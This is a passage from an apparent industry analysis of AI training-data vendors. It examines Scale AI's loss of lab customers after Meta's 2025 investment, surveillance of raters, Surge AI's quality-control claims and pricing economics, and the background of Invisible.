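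Outlier made its raters sign confidentiality agreements, showed them code names instead of customers' names, and barred them from discussing who the customer might be. These rules don't protect a lab's information if the vendor fails to secure its own files.

The simplest explanation for Scale's use of public links is poor management during fast growth, since no known payment rule required them. The usual performance measures may have made the problem worse, because a customer notices immediately when a project starts late, but a publicly accessible document can go unnoticed for years. Scale's contracts may also have capped damages for a leak, as Appen's draft does.

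### Closer monitoring and a California settlement

Scale has since said, in *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors*, that it quadrupled its support team and tested a feature that lets raters ask for more explanation of feedback on their tasks. The feature could help someone in Alderson's position find a mistake before repeating it 37 times. Scale does not say how often raters' questions lead it to reverse a decision.

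Outlier also appears to watch its raters much more closely than Bulba Experts did. In October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four countries. Bot Mutiny reports that noyb alleged up to 19 trackers recorded raters' activity, including keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers at DiPLab, a collective in Paris, found that the records could be used to reproduce a work session as a video. Raters also had to send identity documents and a video of their face to an outside firm. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale rejected the complaints, saying that it discloses these practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators have not yet found any wrongdoing.

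Keystroke records would help Scale catch a rater who pastes in a whole answer, and face checks make it harder to use a purchased account. But a rater can still read a chatbot's answer on a phone and retype it. A reviewer who knows the subject also still has to decide whether the text is correct, because the records only show how it was produced. Noyb has also asked regulators to examine how Outlier assigns tasks, which matters a lot to raters because they earn nothing without tasks.

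The US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale's pay practices in May 2025. A San Francisco court has given preliminary approval to a $12.5 million settlement of McKinney's case, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, a post on the law firm King & Siegel's blog. The settlement covers contributors who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. The amount is about 1.4% of Scale's 2024 revenue. Scale denies liability, and the settlement would end the case without a ruling on whether Scale may cut or refuse a rater's pay when a task runs over time.

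## Why labs left Scale AI after Meta's 2025 investment

Google spent about $150 million with Scale AI in 2024 and planned to spend about $200 million in 2025, despite the spam in Scale's expert programme. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale, and within days Google was reportedly looking for other vendors. Scale and Meta have published the outline of their deal, but the labs' contracts with Scale are secret. OpenAI has confirmed it was leaving, but the evidence about the other labs comes from anonymous sources.

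### One week in June

On June 12, 2025, Meta announced that it was investing $14.3 billion in Scale (Fortune, 2025). The deal valued Scale at more than $29 billion, over twice its 2024 valuation. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) describes the stake as non-voting, so Meta can't use it to elect directors or overrule managers. Scale said its employees and investors would share in the proceeds.

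Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's work on "superintelligence" but kept a seat on Scale's board. He took about ten of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees with him, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). Jason Droege, who had led strategy, became interim chief executive. Meta had been a customer since 2019, and the agreement also expanded its business with Scale.

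Reuters soon reported that Google planned to cut ties with Scale. Ada Derana's copy of the report, *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), cites five anonymous sources for the plan and one for the $200 million budget. Google had already talked to several of Scale's rivals that week.

OpenAI's position seemed to change within days. Right after the deal, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference in Paris that OpenAI would keep working with Scale as one of many vendors. "We don't want to ice the ecosystem," she said (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*). The following week, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was phasing Scale out. The spokesperson said the wind-down had begun before Meta's investment and that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following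 startup’s Meta deal*).

| Customer | Reported decision | Source | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Phasing out its work with Scale | OpenAI spokesperson | Confirmed |
| Google | Leaving on all its key contracts | Several anonymous sources | Declined to comment |
| Microsoft | Backing away | Anonymous sources | Declined to comment |
| xAI | Looking to leave | One anonymous source | No reply |

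OpenAI's two statements are compatible if Friar meant that the remaining work would continue for a while. The claim that the phase-out began before the deal also has some support from outside the company. Reuters' sources had already said that OpenAI decided to pull back several months earlier, and Forbes had reported that it was winding down the work.

It is less clear how completely the labs left. In November 2025 Scale's finance chief, Dennis Cinelli, told CNBC that Scale still worked with "all the major AI labs and tech companies", but he wouldn't discuss individual customers. Newsio's *Scale AI’s life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025), which reproduces the CNBC article, notes that Scale's website named Meta as a client but not OpenAI, Google or xAI. Cinelli's statement could still be true if those labs were placing only a few small orders.

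### What a vendor can learn about a lab

Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* lists unreleased model answers, safety data, grading rubrics and product plans among the things labs give vendors. A competitor could use each of these in a different way.

Answers from an unreleased model show how good it is, and raters' corrections show where it fails. Suppose a lab sends Scale 10,000 answers to tax questions, and raters reject 40% of the answers about inheritance but only 5% of the others. Anyone who sees those results knows that the model is bad at inheritance tax and that the lab will probably try to fix this next.

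Rubrics may be even more useful to a competitor. They record what the lab has decided to reward, often after expensive trial and error, and another lab could use them in its own training with few changes. Safety instructions show which requests a lab wants its model to refuse, and examples of failures show which attacks still work.

A vendor can also learn about a lab's plans and results from its orders. A lab that suddenly wants 50,000 tasks in spreadsheet software is probably preparing an agent for office work, and the vendor finds out months before the public does. If the lab tries five kinds of data and reorders only one, the vendor can guess which kind improved the model. Its sales staff could work this out from invoices without opening a customer's files.

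A person can leave a company with a lot of valuable knowledge without copying anything. Until June 12, Wang ran a company that sold data to most of Meta's competitors, and he probably knew what they were buying in large quantities. The Information raised the possibility that Scale could reveal customers' secret post-training methods to Meta. There is no public evidence that Scale, Wang or the employees who left with him did so. Labs that left Scale could keep their future plans from it, but they couldn't take back whatever Wang already knew about their past orders.

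### Would Scale's promises have protected Google?

On June 18, Scale promised in *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025) not to give Meta access to its internal systems or to other customers' confidential information. It said that Meta would be subject to the same protections and restrictions as any other customer. It also said that Wang would take no part in daily management, and that its conflict-of-interest rules provided for directors to recuse themselves from matters in which they had a competing interest. According to Scale, it kept each customer's data separate and outside firms tested its security. On July 1, Droege told Bloomberg that Meta had "no preferential access" to anything (*Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal*, 2025).

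These promises protect reasonably well against the crudest risk, that Meta orders Scale to hand over Google's files. Meta has no votes, so it can't replace a manager who refuses. A director who passed on a customer's secrets would breach his duty to Scale, and the customer might sue.

But if Meta has no votes, other shareholders have a larger share of the votes. Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal* covered the investment under the heading "Wang Sells But Keeps Control of Scale AI". If that was right, Meta had no formal control over Scale but employed the person who controlled it. Wang's role is still a little unclear. Scale described him as a director in 2025, while Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026) calls him Scale's chairman.

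Meta's 49% stake in Scale gave it a rather weak financial reason to protect Scale's reputation, even though Scale would lose customers after a leak. If Scale kept half of its revenue after paying raters, as Sacra's estimate of its margin implies, Google's $200 million would have left it with $100 million. Meta's share of that would be $49 million a year, before Scale's other costs. By comparison, Meta spent $17 billion on capital investment in the second quarter of 2025 alone, according to VectorShift's summary of its results.

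Meta also paid about 16 times Scale's 2024 revenue for its stake. It probably cared more about hiring Wang and securing its own data supply than about Scale's income from Google.

Recusal has limits too, because Wang could sit out a board vote on a contract with Google and still remember, when choosing what data Meta should buy, which data other labs kept reordering. Google would find it very hard to prove that he had used this knowledge, since labs often arrive at the same idea independently.

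Scale's security record made matters worse. By June 26, GuruFocus' *Scale AI Faces Security Concerns Over Use of Public Google Docs* (2025) had reported on the public links to Scale's project files. The links were unrelated to Meta's stake, but the news came about a week after Scale told customers that their data was safe and separate.

Google had reason to leave Scale even if it thought a leak was unlikely. Suppose changing vendors would cost $10 million in delays and retraining, and a leak of Google's plans would cost $1 billion. Leaving makes sense if staying adds more than a 1% chance of such a leak. Two of Reuters' sources said Google could leave quickly because of how data-labelling contracts are structured, which suggests short notice periods or small orders, like those Innodata describes. Scale could perhaps have reduced the risk by removing Wang from the board or letting customers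 audit its records, but neither step would have returned the risk to its level before the deal.

### Conflict of interest, poor quality or a need for experts

The conflict of interest explains Google's decision best. Google had been trying to spread its work among more vendors for over a year, according to three of Reuters' sources, but it still planned to raise its spending with Scale by a third, or $50 million. It started talking to Scale's rivals about moving much of that work in the same week that news of Meta's investment broke. Google probably wouldn't have planned to spend more with Scale if it had been about to leave over quality.

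The worst documented quality problems also came too early to explain why Google left when it did. The leaked records of spam in Google's expert programme end in April 2024, more than a year before it left. Google may have disliked what it received but kept buying because no other vendor could deliver as much. In that case, poor quality would help explain why Google wanted more vendors, and the Meta deal would explain why it suddenly wanted to leave Scale altogether. The $200 million figure for Google's planned spending comes from a single source, and this argument would be weaker if Google had planned to spend less.

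OpenAI's case is different. Its spokesperson said that over the previous six to 12 months OpenAI had concluded that it needed more expertise than Scale could provide. OpenAI was building reasoning models and agents, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it increasingly relied on newer vendors such as Mercor. It also spent far less with Scale than Google did. The timing and lower spending are consistent with a gradual move to expert data, though the Meta deal may have led OpenAI to complete that move sooner.

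This explanation overlaps with a complaint about quality, because a physics answer from someone who falsely claims a physics degree is bad work and also shows that the vendor lacks experts. OpenAI did not say whether Scale had too few qualified people or had failed to check its workers' qualifications.

Scale had been trying to adapt. Reuters reported that a single expert annotation could cost as much as $100. Droege said in September 2025 that roughly 15% of Scale's contributors had PhDs and 25% had master's degrees, according to TBPN Digest (2025). These percentages cover the whole network and don't show who worked for a particular lab. They may also be unreliable, because Scale had earlier failed to check degrees.

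A shift to expert data would have affected most of Scale's large customers, because they were all training similar models. In an article written just before the deal, The Information described a race to hire people with PhDs to spend hours writing out solutions to hard scientific problems. But this shift had been going on for months, so it can't explain why Google changed its plans in a week.

There is too little evidence to determine why Microsoft and xAI reportedly pulled back from Scale. Reports say they did so when Meta's deal became public, which fits concern about a conflict of interest. But nobody has published what they spent with Scale or whether they had complained about its work.

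### Scale after the deal

In July 2025 Scale laid off 200 full-time employees, about 14% of its staff. Droege told employees that the cuts would help Scale respond faster to market changes. Scale nevertheless told Forbes that its 2025 revenue was just under $1 billion, up from $870 million. Heath (2026) reports in *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal* that Scale signed more than half of the year's contracts in one quarter.

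This growth of nearly 15% shows that Scale survived, but the labs' departures may still have done considerable harm. Google had supplied about 17% of revenue in 2024, and it was still a customer with a growing budget for more than five months of 2025. Cinelli said in November that the data business had grown every month since the deal, but that would also be true if sales had fallen sharply in June and then partly recovered.

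Meta's own orders may account for much of the recovery, since the two companies had agreed to do more business together. Scale hasn't published Meta's share of its revenue. If Meta replaced Google as the largest customer, Scale became more dependent on its largest shareholder. Scale would have good reason to give Meta its best raters and fastest service, whatever its written policy, which would make Meta's competitors harder to win back.

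Scale put most of its new effort into a different business, building AI applications for companies and governments. Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (September 2025) describes this plan, and Forbes later named Ernst & Young, Paramount and Cisco among the customers. Cinelli said that revenue from applications doubled from the first half of 2025 to the second, and that he expected it to become Scale's main source of income.

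The US Department of Defense became an especially important customer. It signed a $99 million contract with Scale in August 2025 and another for $100 million in September. It then raised the second to $500 million in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). Such contracts can run for several years, so these sums aren't annual revenue. Meta's stake matters less to customers like armies and accounting firms, which don't compete with Meta to build the best model. Reuters' sources had expected Scale's government and self-driving car customers to stay.

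In July 2026 Scale chose Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as its next permanent chief executive. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, treats the choice as a sign of Scale's move towards business customers. By December, the only frontier lab on Sina Finance's short list of Scale's customers was Meta. The others were Ernst & Young, the Mayo Clinic and the Defense Department.

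That month Scale also cut dozens of jobs from its frontier data team, which works with AI labs. It said it was still investing in the business and was reorganising the team to suit labs' changing needs. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) names OpenAI and Google among the labs the team serves. Neither company has confirmed that it was still a customer in late 2026, but if they were, they had either come back or never completely left.

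Faisal reports that Scale was aiming for revenue of more than $1 billion in 2026. By mid-2026, Mercor's annualised revenue had reached $2 billion. Scale therefore probably lost much of its market share, even though its revenue didn't collapse as Appen's had.

### Who gained the work

Scale's competitors almost immediately announced a surge in new business. The table lists what their executives said in June 2025. Alex Ratner's figures for Snorkel AI come from Bloomberg's *Scale AI Rivals See Customer Demand Surge After Meta Investment* (2025), and Brendan Foody's remark about Mercor comes from *OpenAI Begins ‘Phasing Out’ Scale AI, but It’s Not Because of Meta* (Johnivan, 2025).

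| Vendor | What its executive said |
|---|---|
| Labelbox | It would probably gain "hundreds of millions" of dollars in revenue by the end of 2025 |
| Handshake | Demand had tripled overnight |
| Snorkel AI | Dozens of inquiries had led to potential deals worth tens of millions of dollars |
| Mercor | It was seeing a "huge influx" of demand from Scale's customers |

These claims were good advertising, and they probably count some of the same work more than once. When a customer asks five vendors for quotes on one project, all five can truthfully report new demand, although most of them won't get the work. If Google spent its 2025 budget for Scale evenly, about $108 million was left in mid-June, which is less than Labelbox's forecast alone. OpenAI had little work to move, and Scale's total revenue rose over the year.

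*How Meta's $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025) covered the flurry of deals. According to AllMind AI's summary of the article, Appen compared the disruption to an oil pipeline exploding. Yet Appen's revenue outside China fell sharply in 2025.

Handshake and Surge seem to have benefited from labs leaving Scale. Sacra's *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus* lists them among several vendors that did, citing Prolific, another company that supplies people for research and AI training. Labs were also buying much more data overall, and no public source shows how much of the two companies' growth came from Scale's former customers.

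Jonathan Siddharth, the chief executive of Scale's competitor Turing, said labs had learned that neutrality was "no longer optional", meaning that a vendor shouldn't belong to one of its customers' competitors. This requirement is sensible but fairly narrow. An independent vendor has no owner with a motive to ask for a competitor's secrets, but it still works for several competing labs, may reuse what it learns from one on another's projects, and can lose files by accident. It may also favour a customer that supplies most of its revenue. Some vendors, including Mercor, have also faced questions about selling to Chinese labs. Labs therefore still have to control what an independent vendor sees.

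### Splitting orders among vendors

Meta still used other vendors after the investment, though it owned 49% of Scale. In August 2025, Smith (2025) reported that contract workers had reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots through two platforms, Scale's Outlier and its competitor Alignerr. Their contracts may have predated the investment, but Meta also kept using Sama until 2026.

A lab that splits its orders among vendors can move work quickly if one of them fails, changes owner or raises its prices. It can also compare the vendors' work. An analyst quoted in Computerworld's *Meta's $14.3B stake triggers Scale AI customer exodus* said that the growing number of vendors gives customers more leverage, but also more responsibility, because the vendors differ in how they employ raters and check quality. Droege answered that few vendors could deliver as much as Scale. This is an advantage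 when a lab needs a very large order quickly, and may be one reason Google had stayed.

If a lab gives medicine to one vendor, law to another and coding to a third, each vendor sees only part of the lab's plans, but the lab can't easily tell which vendor is best because the tasks differ. If it gives all three the same kind of task, it can compare them directly, but all three learn the same secrets.

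Using more vendors also raises the chance of a leak. If each vendor has a 2% chance of a leak in a year, independently of the others, a lab with five vendors has a 9.6% chance of at least one (1 − 0.98^5). If the lab has divided its plans evenly among them, a typical leak exposes a fifth as much as it would with a single vendor. The average loss is about the same, but the lab is much less likely to have all its plans exposed at once. This assumes that the vendors don't share raters, but freelancers often work for several platforms.

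Splitting orders also changes the vendors' incentives. A vendor that knows the lab is comparing samples has a reason to improve whatever the lab measures, but a vendor with only a fifth of the work may decide that training raters thoroughly for one customer isn't worthwhile. The lab also has to explain its standards to all five vendors. If one vendor's raters prefer short answers and another's prefer detailed ones, the combined preference data will contain disagreements unrelated to the quality of the answers.

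### Hiring raters directly

A lab can avoid much of this by employing raters itself. Foody told Reuters in June 2025 that many labs wanted to do so to keep their data secure. He had a commercial interest in saying this, because Mercor also sells technology for recruiting in-house raters. But Faisal reported in December 2026 that the largest labs were doing more of their data work themselves.

Employees can ask the researchers about unclear instructions, and the researchers can watch the employees work. But the lab has to pay employees even when it has no work for them. Suppose a lawyer earns $100 an hour and a vendor adds a 35% mark-up. A lab that needs 500 hours of legal work a year would pay the vendor $67,500, but would pay an employee $200,000 for a 2,000-hour year. Ignoring benefits and recruiting costs, the employee is cheaper only if the lab has more than about 1,480 hours of useful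 work, or about three-quarters of the year.

This makes direct hiring attractive for steady or very sensitive work, such as writing rubrics, but much less attractive for a sudden order in an unusual field. A lab could write the rubrics itself and use outside raters for the high-volume rating, though the raters would still see some of its criteria.

Using existing staff to label data avoids recruitment, but they may resent the work. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Meta had drafted elite engineers to label data in a unit of 6,500 people. Many were furious, and Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious". An engineer may be very good at judging code, but one who resents the task and wants their old job back has little reason to label hundreds of examples carefully.

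## Surge AI and Invisible: selling finished work on quality

Surge AI had passed Scale in revenue even before Meta's investment in Scale led labs to switch to its competitors. Surge charges more than the other competitors, and its founder, Edwin Chen, says its data is better. Invisible Technologies also sells labs finished work, but it grew out of an outsourcing business.

Both companies are private, and their contracts with labs are secret. Most of the evidence about Surge's quality control comes from Chen and the company's blog. Most of the figures on its revenue and customers come from investor researchers, and most of the complaints about pay come from the lawyers suing Surge.

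### Revenue without investors

According to Contrary Research, Surge has published no revenue figure more recent than its $1.2 billion for 2024. Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, gives $1.4 billion, apparently for 2025, without naming a source. If that is right, Surge grew by about 17% in the year labs were leaving Scale, while Scale grew by nearly 15%. Surge may have gained less from Scale's trouble than the excitement among competitors suggested, or it may have lost work elsewhere.

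Chen said in *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini* (Lenny's Podcast, 2025) that Surge passed $1 billion with fewer than 100 people. Sacra's *Surge AI* reports 130 full-time employees, and Contrary Research reports 250 people, including part-timers and consultants. None of these figures includes the raters, who work as contractors. Estimates of how many raters there are range from 50,000 to more than a million, and the higher figure probably includes many people who signed up but rarely work.

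In July 2025 Surge began its first talks with outside investors. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing Reuters, reported a target valuation of $15 billion, and by September the valuation under discussion was $30 billion. Surge had not announced a completed deal by August 2026. Sacra lists $1 billion of "funding" for 2025, but that was the amount Surge hoped to raise.

Chen told Every (2026) that because Surge has no venture investors, it doesn't have to show a board rising numbers every month and can think about the long term. This is plausible, but Chen reportedly owns about 75% of the company. If Surge saves a dollar by checking work less, about 75 cents of it belongs to him, and he bears the same share of the loss if a customer leaves as a result. So he still has a financial reason to make cuts that customers won't notice.

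Sacra attributes Surge's revenue to about 12 labs, an average of roughly $100 million each. Meta spent $150 million in 2024, or 12.5% of Surge's revenue. If Meta was the largest customer, Surge depended much less on a single customer than Innodata does.

Surge has still lost important customers. Cohere, one of its earliest, moved the work in-house in 2023. OpenAI dropped Surge in 2025 after about four years but kept buying from Mercor and Invisible. Sacra says that long-term contracts make Surge's revenue stable, but the two departures better fit Contrary Research's view that customers can switch easily.

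### A good poem about the moon

Chen explains quality using an eight-line poem about the moon. A careless vendor checks only that the text is a poem, has eight lines and contains the word "moon". Chen wants a poem that surprises readers and teaches them something about moonlight. There are many ways to write one, so vendors can't test for that quality with a gold item that has a single right answer.

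Agreement between raters doesn't help much either. Surge AI's *The pitfalls of inter-rater reliability in data labeling and machine learning* gives a puzzle in which Jack, who is married, looks at Anne, and Anne looks at George, who is unmarried. The solver has to decide whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person. Surge says 80% of people answer that it is impossible to tell. The correct answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. A vendor that scores raters by agreement would reward the 80% and penalise the people who solved the puzzle. Raters who share an office can also raise their scores by coordinating their answers.

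Disagreement can be useful information. Surge asked five raters whether two tweets were funny. Two of them liked the first tweet and nobody liked the second, so a majority vote would label both "not funny". Surge recommends training on the average score instead, which keeps the difference. (Its post puts the first tweet's score at 66%, but two out of five is 40%.)

Surge still uses the standard measures. According to Sacra, its dashboards show agreement between raters, accuracy on gold items and a trust rating for each worker, and its software sends poor labels to another rater. In its post, Surge accepts agreement as a good measure for simple tasks, such as spotting an obvious swear word.

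Chen says Surge collects "thousands of signals" on harder work, including raters' keystrokes, their speed and reviews of what they produce. It also trains models on raters' output to see whether the models improve. He compares this to Google Search, which has to remove spam and find the best page.

Records of keystrokes and speed should help Surge remove spam. A rater who submits a finished poem after ten seconds probably pasted it. But these records contain little information about whether the poem is good, so Surge also needs reviewers with good taste.

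Training a model on the work is a small version of the ablation tests that labs run. It is most useful for code or mathematics, where software can score the results, whereas a person still has to judge a model's poems. One rater's 40 poems are unlikely to change a model enough to measure, so Surge presumably has to pool the work of many raters. Chen is the only source for this account, and he gave no figures for how much these methods improve on an ordinary review.

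### When a higher price is worth paying

Surge reportedly charges between 50% more than its competitors and ten times as much, and the case for paying is very different at each end of that range. Suppose an ordinary vendor charges $20 an item and gets 20% of the items wrong, while a premium vendor gets 2% wrong. On an order of 1,000 items, the premium vendor avoids 180 errors. Each avoided error costs the buyer about $56 if the premium vendor charges $30 an item, and $1,000 if it charges $200.

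| Premium vendor's price | Extra cost of 1,000 items | Cost of each error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $10,000 | $56 |
| $60 | $40,000 | $222 |
| $200 | $180,000 | $1,000 |

The lab could also buy the cheap items and check them itself. If a check costs $25 and catches every error, each good item costs ($20 + $25) / 0.8, or about $56. Compared with that, the $30 vendor is a bargain and the $60 vendor is slightly too expensive, even before counting its remaining errors.

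The $200 price makes sense only if a check costs at least $140, or if the lab can't do the check at all. That could be true of a long legal analysis, which may take a second lawyer nearly as long to check as it took the first to write, but it is very unlikely for a photo label. A large premium is therefore easiest to justify for difficult work, which is also the hardest for the customer to judge.

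### What a pilot can measure

A pilot can easily miss small differences in quality. Suppose a lab buys 200 items from each of two vendors and finds that 90% of one sample and 94% of the other are correct. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by luck, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{200} + \frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{200}} \approx 0.027$$

or 2.7 percentage points. A gap of four points could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level, the lab would need a little over 700 items from each vendor. At $100 an item, the two samples would cost more than $140,000, and the lab would also have to pay experts to grade them.

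A pilot can also mislead because the vendor knows it is a pilot. A vendor with 20 excellent chemists and 200 average ones will naturally give the pilot to the 20, but a later order for 50,000 items has to go to everyone. A lab can guard against this by continuing to compare vendors after the pilot, with graders judging randomly chosen items from ordinary deliveries without knowing which vendor supplied them.

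The graders' standard matters as much as the size of the sample. Chen says some labs judge a poem by checking whether it follows the instructions, while those with better taste look for subtler qualities. This flatters the customers who pay Surge's prices, but the basic point is right, because a lab that only checks instructions won't give a vendor credit for a beautiful poem.

### Is Surge's data better?

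Some of the favourable evidence comes from customers. Anthropic cofounder Jared Kaplan called Surge "an excellent partner" in a case study published by Surge. Cohere saw "big lifts" in its models' performance from Surge's data, though it later stopped being a customer. These customers have seen the data, but vendors choose which testimonials to publish.

Surge has also published tests of its own material. Sacra reports that training on CoreCraft, a Surge dataset of simulated office work, raised the score of the model GLM 4.6 from 25.37% to 36.76% on tasks it hadn't trained on. This shows that the data can teach a model something beyond the particular examples, but it doesn't show that a competitor's data would have done worse.

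Contrary Research puts more weight on the labs' use of Surge's benchmarks, the public tests Surge designs to compare models. In July 2026 OpenAI cited GDP.pdf, a test of reading complicated documents, when it released GPT-5.6. Anthropic cited the same test and Riemann-bench, a test of research-level mathematics, in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The labs presumably wouldn't have cited these tests if they thought the answers were full of mistakes.

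But a vendor can give a benchmark to its best experts and spend months on it, while a large training order has to be ready sooner and needs many more people. Benchmarks also help Surge sell data. If GDP.pdf shows that a lab's model misreads tables, Surge can offer examples that teach the model to read them.

A more convincing test would be to pay Surge and a competitor $1 million each for the same kind of data, train identical models on what they deliver, and compare the results. The budgets have to be equal because the cheaper vendor would supply more items, which might make up for lower quality. Customers' spending is some evidence that Surge would do well. Google bought much more after its researchers had used the data, though perhaps partly because its other vendors couldn't supply enough.

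### What raters earn

In August 2026 Surge's subsidiary Data Annotation advertised $25 to $50 an hour for general work and $75 to $150 for specialists in fields such as law and medicine. Sacra puts pay at 30 to 40 cents per working minute, or $18 to $24 an hour. The effective hourly rate is lower if working minutes exclude preparation.

Unpaid preparation is one of the complaints in a proposed class action against Surge. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025), the plaintiff sued in a California court on May 20, 2025, alleging that Surge deliberately treats employees as contractors and so denies them the minimum wage, overtime pay and breaks. Clarkson Law Firm, which represents the plaintiff, also says in *Clarkson Represents Surge AI Workers in Labor Law Class Action* that Surge requires raters to train and learn about new projects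 off the clock. Sacra also mentions an allegation that tight time limits on tasks reduce hourly pay.

Surge has called the lawsuit "without merit" and is defending itself. Contractors who work for several platforms may value the freedom to choose their hours, but Clarkson says that raters have little or no control over their projects, pay or deadlines.

The case hasn't revealed what labs pay Surge per hour of work, but an example shows how a lab could pay extra for quality without its raters earning more. Suppose a competitor pays a rater $30 an hour and adds a 35% mark-up, so the customer pays $40.50 and the vendor keeps $10.50. If Surge pays the same $30 but charges 50% more than the competitor, the customer pays $60.75 and Surge keeps $30.75, almost three times as much. Surge has to pay for tests, reviewers and repeated work out of that $30.75, and the rest goes to overhead or profit.

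A fixed project price also lets a vendor profit by not paying raters for preparation, though this is risky for a company that sells close attention to detail. If 500 raters each spend three hours reading instructions, the vendor saves $45,000 by not paying them $30 an hour for that time.

Rejected work raises a similar problem. When Surge sends a poor label to a second rater, it pays twice if it still pays the first one. If it doesn't, raters have to worry that the system may not recognise an unusual but correct answer, like the one a minority gave to the puzzle about Anne. *Surge AI*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, mentions criticism of Data Annotation for cancelling accounts without explanation. Raters who aren't told why they lost their accounts can't learn from a mistake or show that they didn't make one.

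### Rules the customer had not seen

The two Surge documents that leaked in July 2025 concern the content of the work. Under the safety guidelines for raters, a chatbot should refuse to explain how to break into an office building but could explain in general terms how people avoid security, according to Futurism. Surge replied that the document was several years old and "purely for our internal research", but Futurism reported that it was last updated in July 2024, a year before the leak.

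The other document, a spreadsheet for work on Anthropic's Claude, listed approved sources, such as Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and barred ones, including *The New York Times* and Reddit. beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI* quotes Anthropic as saying it had no role in creating the list and hadn't known about it. Surge declined to comment on that point.

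Keeping raters away from certain websites could affect which sources Claude treats as trustworthy, even if there are good reasons to exclude unreliable ones. A vendor that runs the whole project has to make many such decisions. If Anthropic's account is right, its researchers didn't know about the list and could have spent weeks looking for the cause of an odd preference in the model. A lab that buys finished work can avoid this by asking for the raters' instructions along with the data.

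### Invisible's route from errands to training data

Invisible Technologies started around 2015 as a personal-assistant bot that passed people's requests to workers overseas. AI labs later hired those workers to produce training data, and the company began to report twentyfold increases in revenue, according to *Feeding the machine*. The article doesn't give the revenue Invisible started from. In 2025 the company appointed a former McKinsey executive as chief executive, took venture funding and began to present itself as an AI training company.

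Customers of Invisible's original business could easily judge the results. Someone who asks an assistant to book a restaurant table finds out that evening whether it worked, but a lab that orders 5,000 conversations about tax law may not find the bad ones for months, if ever. Invisible's experience of dividing work into steps and delivering it on time is useful to a lab, but it doesn't by itself let the company tell good tax advice from bad.

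As a data scientist at Google, Twitter and Facebook, Chen had received badly labelled data from vendors, and he built Surge around checking it. He calls most of his competitors "body shops", meaning that they supply large numbers of people and hope the work is good, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. OpenAI dropped Surge and kept Invisible, which suggests that at least one experienced customer didn't rank vendors this way, although price or the type of work could explain its choice as well as quality could.

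The companies also have different owners. Invisible's venture investors will probably want fast growth, while Chen can accept a slower year. This could matter when a large customer wants more work than the vendor can check properly. But either company keeps whatever it saves on labour when it sells a managed service for a fixed fee.

### When repeat orders protect quality

Some savings on labour do no harm. If better software lets a rater finish in 20 minutes instead of 30, the vendor earns more and the lab gets the same data. Dropping a second review also saves the vendor money, but it lets more errors through, and the lab's invoice is the same in both cases.

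As with Appen's warranty, the prospect of later orders can make the second review worth paying for. Suppose the vendor earns $4 million a quarter from one customer after paying raters, and could save another $1 million by skipping the second review for one quarter. If the customer notices, it pays for that quarter's work but places no more orders. The table shows how the vendor's incentive to skip the review varies with how long the customer would otherwise have stayed.

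| Further quarters of orders | Money at risk | Skipping the review pays if the chance of discovery is |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | Anything |
| One | $4 million | Below 25% |
| Eight | $32 million | Below about 3% |

A vendor that expects its customer to move the work in-house, as Cohere did, is close to the first row. The labs' freedom to leave at short notice lets them punish bad work quickly, but it also makes vendors less confident that good work will bring years of orders.

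A high price can discourage a vendor from skipping the review, even if none of it reaches the raters, because a vendor with a larger margin has more to lose. If the vendor kept only $1 million a quarter, eight quarters of orders would be worth $8 million, and skipping the review would pay whenever the chance of discovery was below 12.5%. This may be a better argument for Surge's prices than the cost of its quality control, but it holds only if the lab has a reasonable chance of noticing bad data and tracing it to the right vendor. When a model trains on a mixture from five vendors, the lab has to keep and test each vendor's data separately.

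A vendor that does poor work for one customer can lose others as its reputation spreads. Chen says Surge had to win its early business through word of mouth among researchers, and researchers who change labs can take their opinions of vendors with them. Confidentiality limits this, since labs are reluctant to discuss what they bought or how it affected their models.

Vendors can also win repeat orders with work that the customer mistakes for good. Chen complains that many labs try to climb a public leaderboard where people spend two seconds choosing between answers and vote for the flashier one. A vendor that supplies such a lab with long, confident answers full of bold type may raise the lab's score and get the next order, although a careful reader would have preferred shorter, more accurate ones.

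## Mercor: a share of experts' hourly pay

Mercor mostly sells experts' time and makes money by charging labs more for each hour than it pays the expert. Surge, by contrast, usually quotes a lab one price for a finished project.

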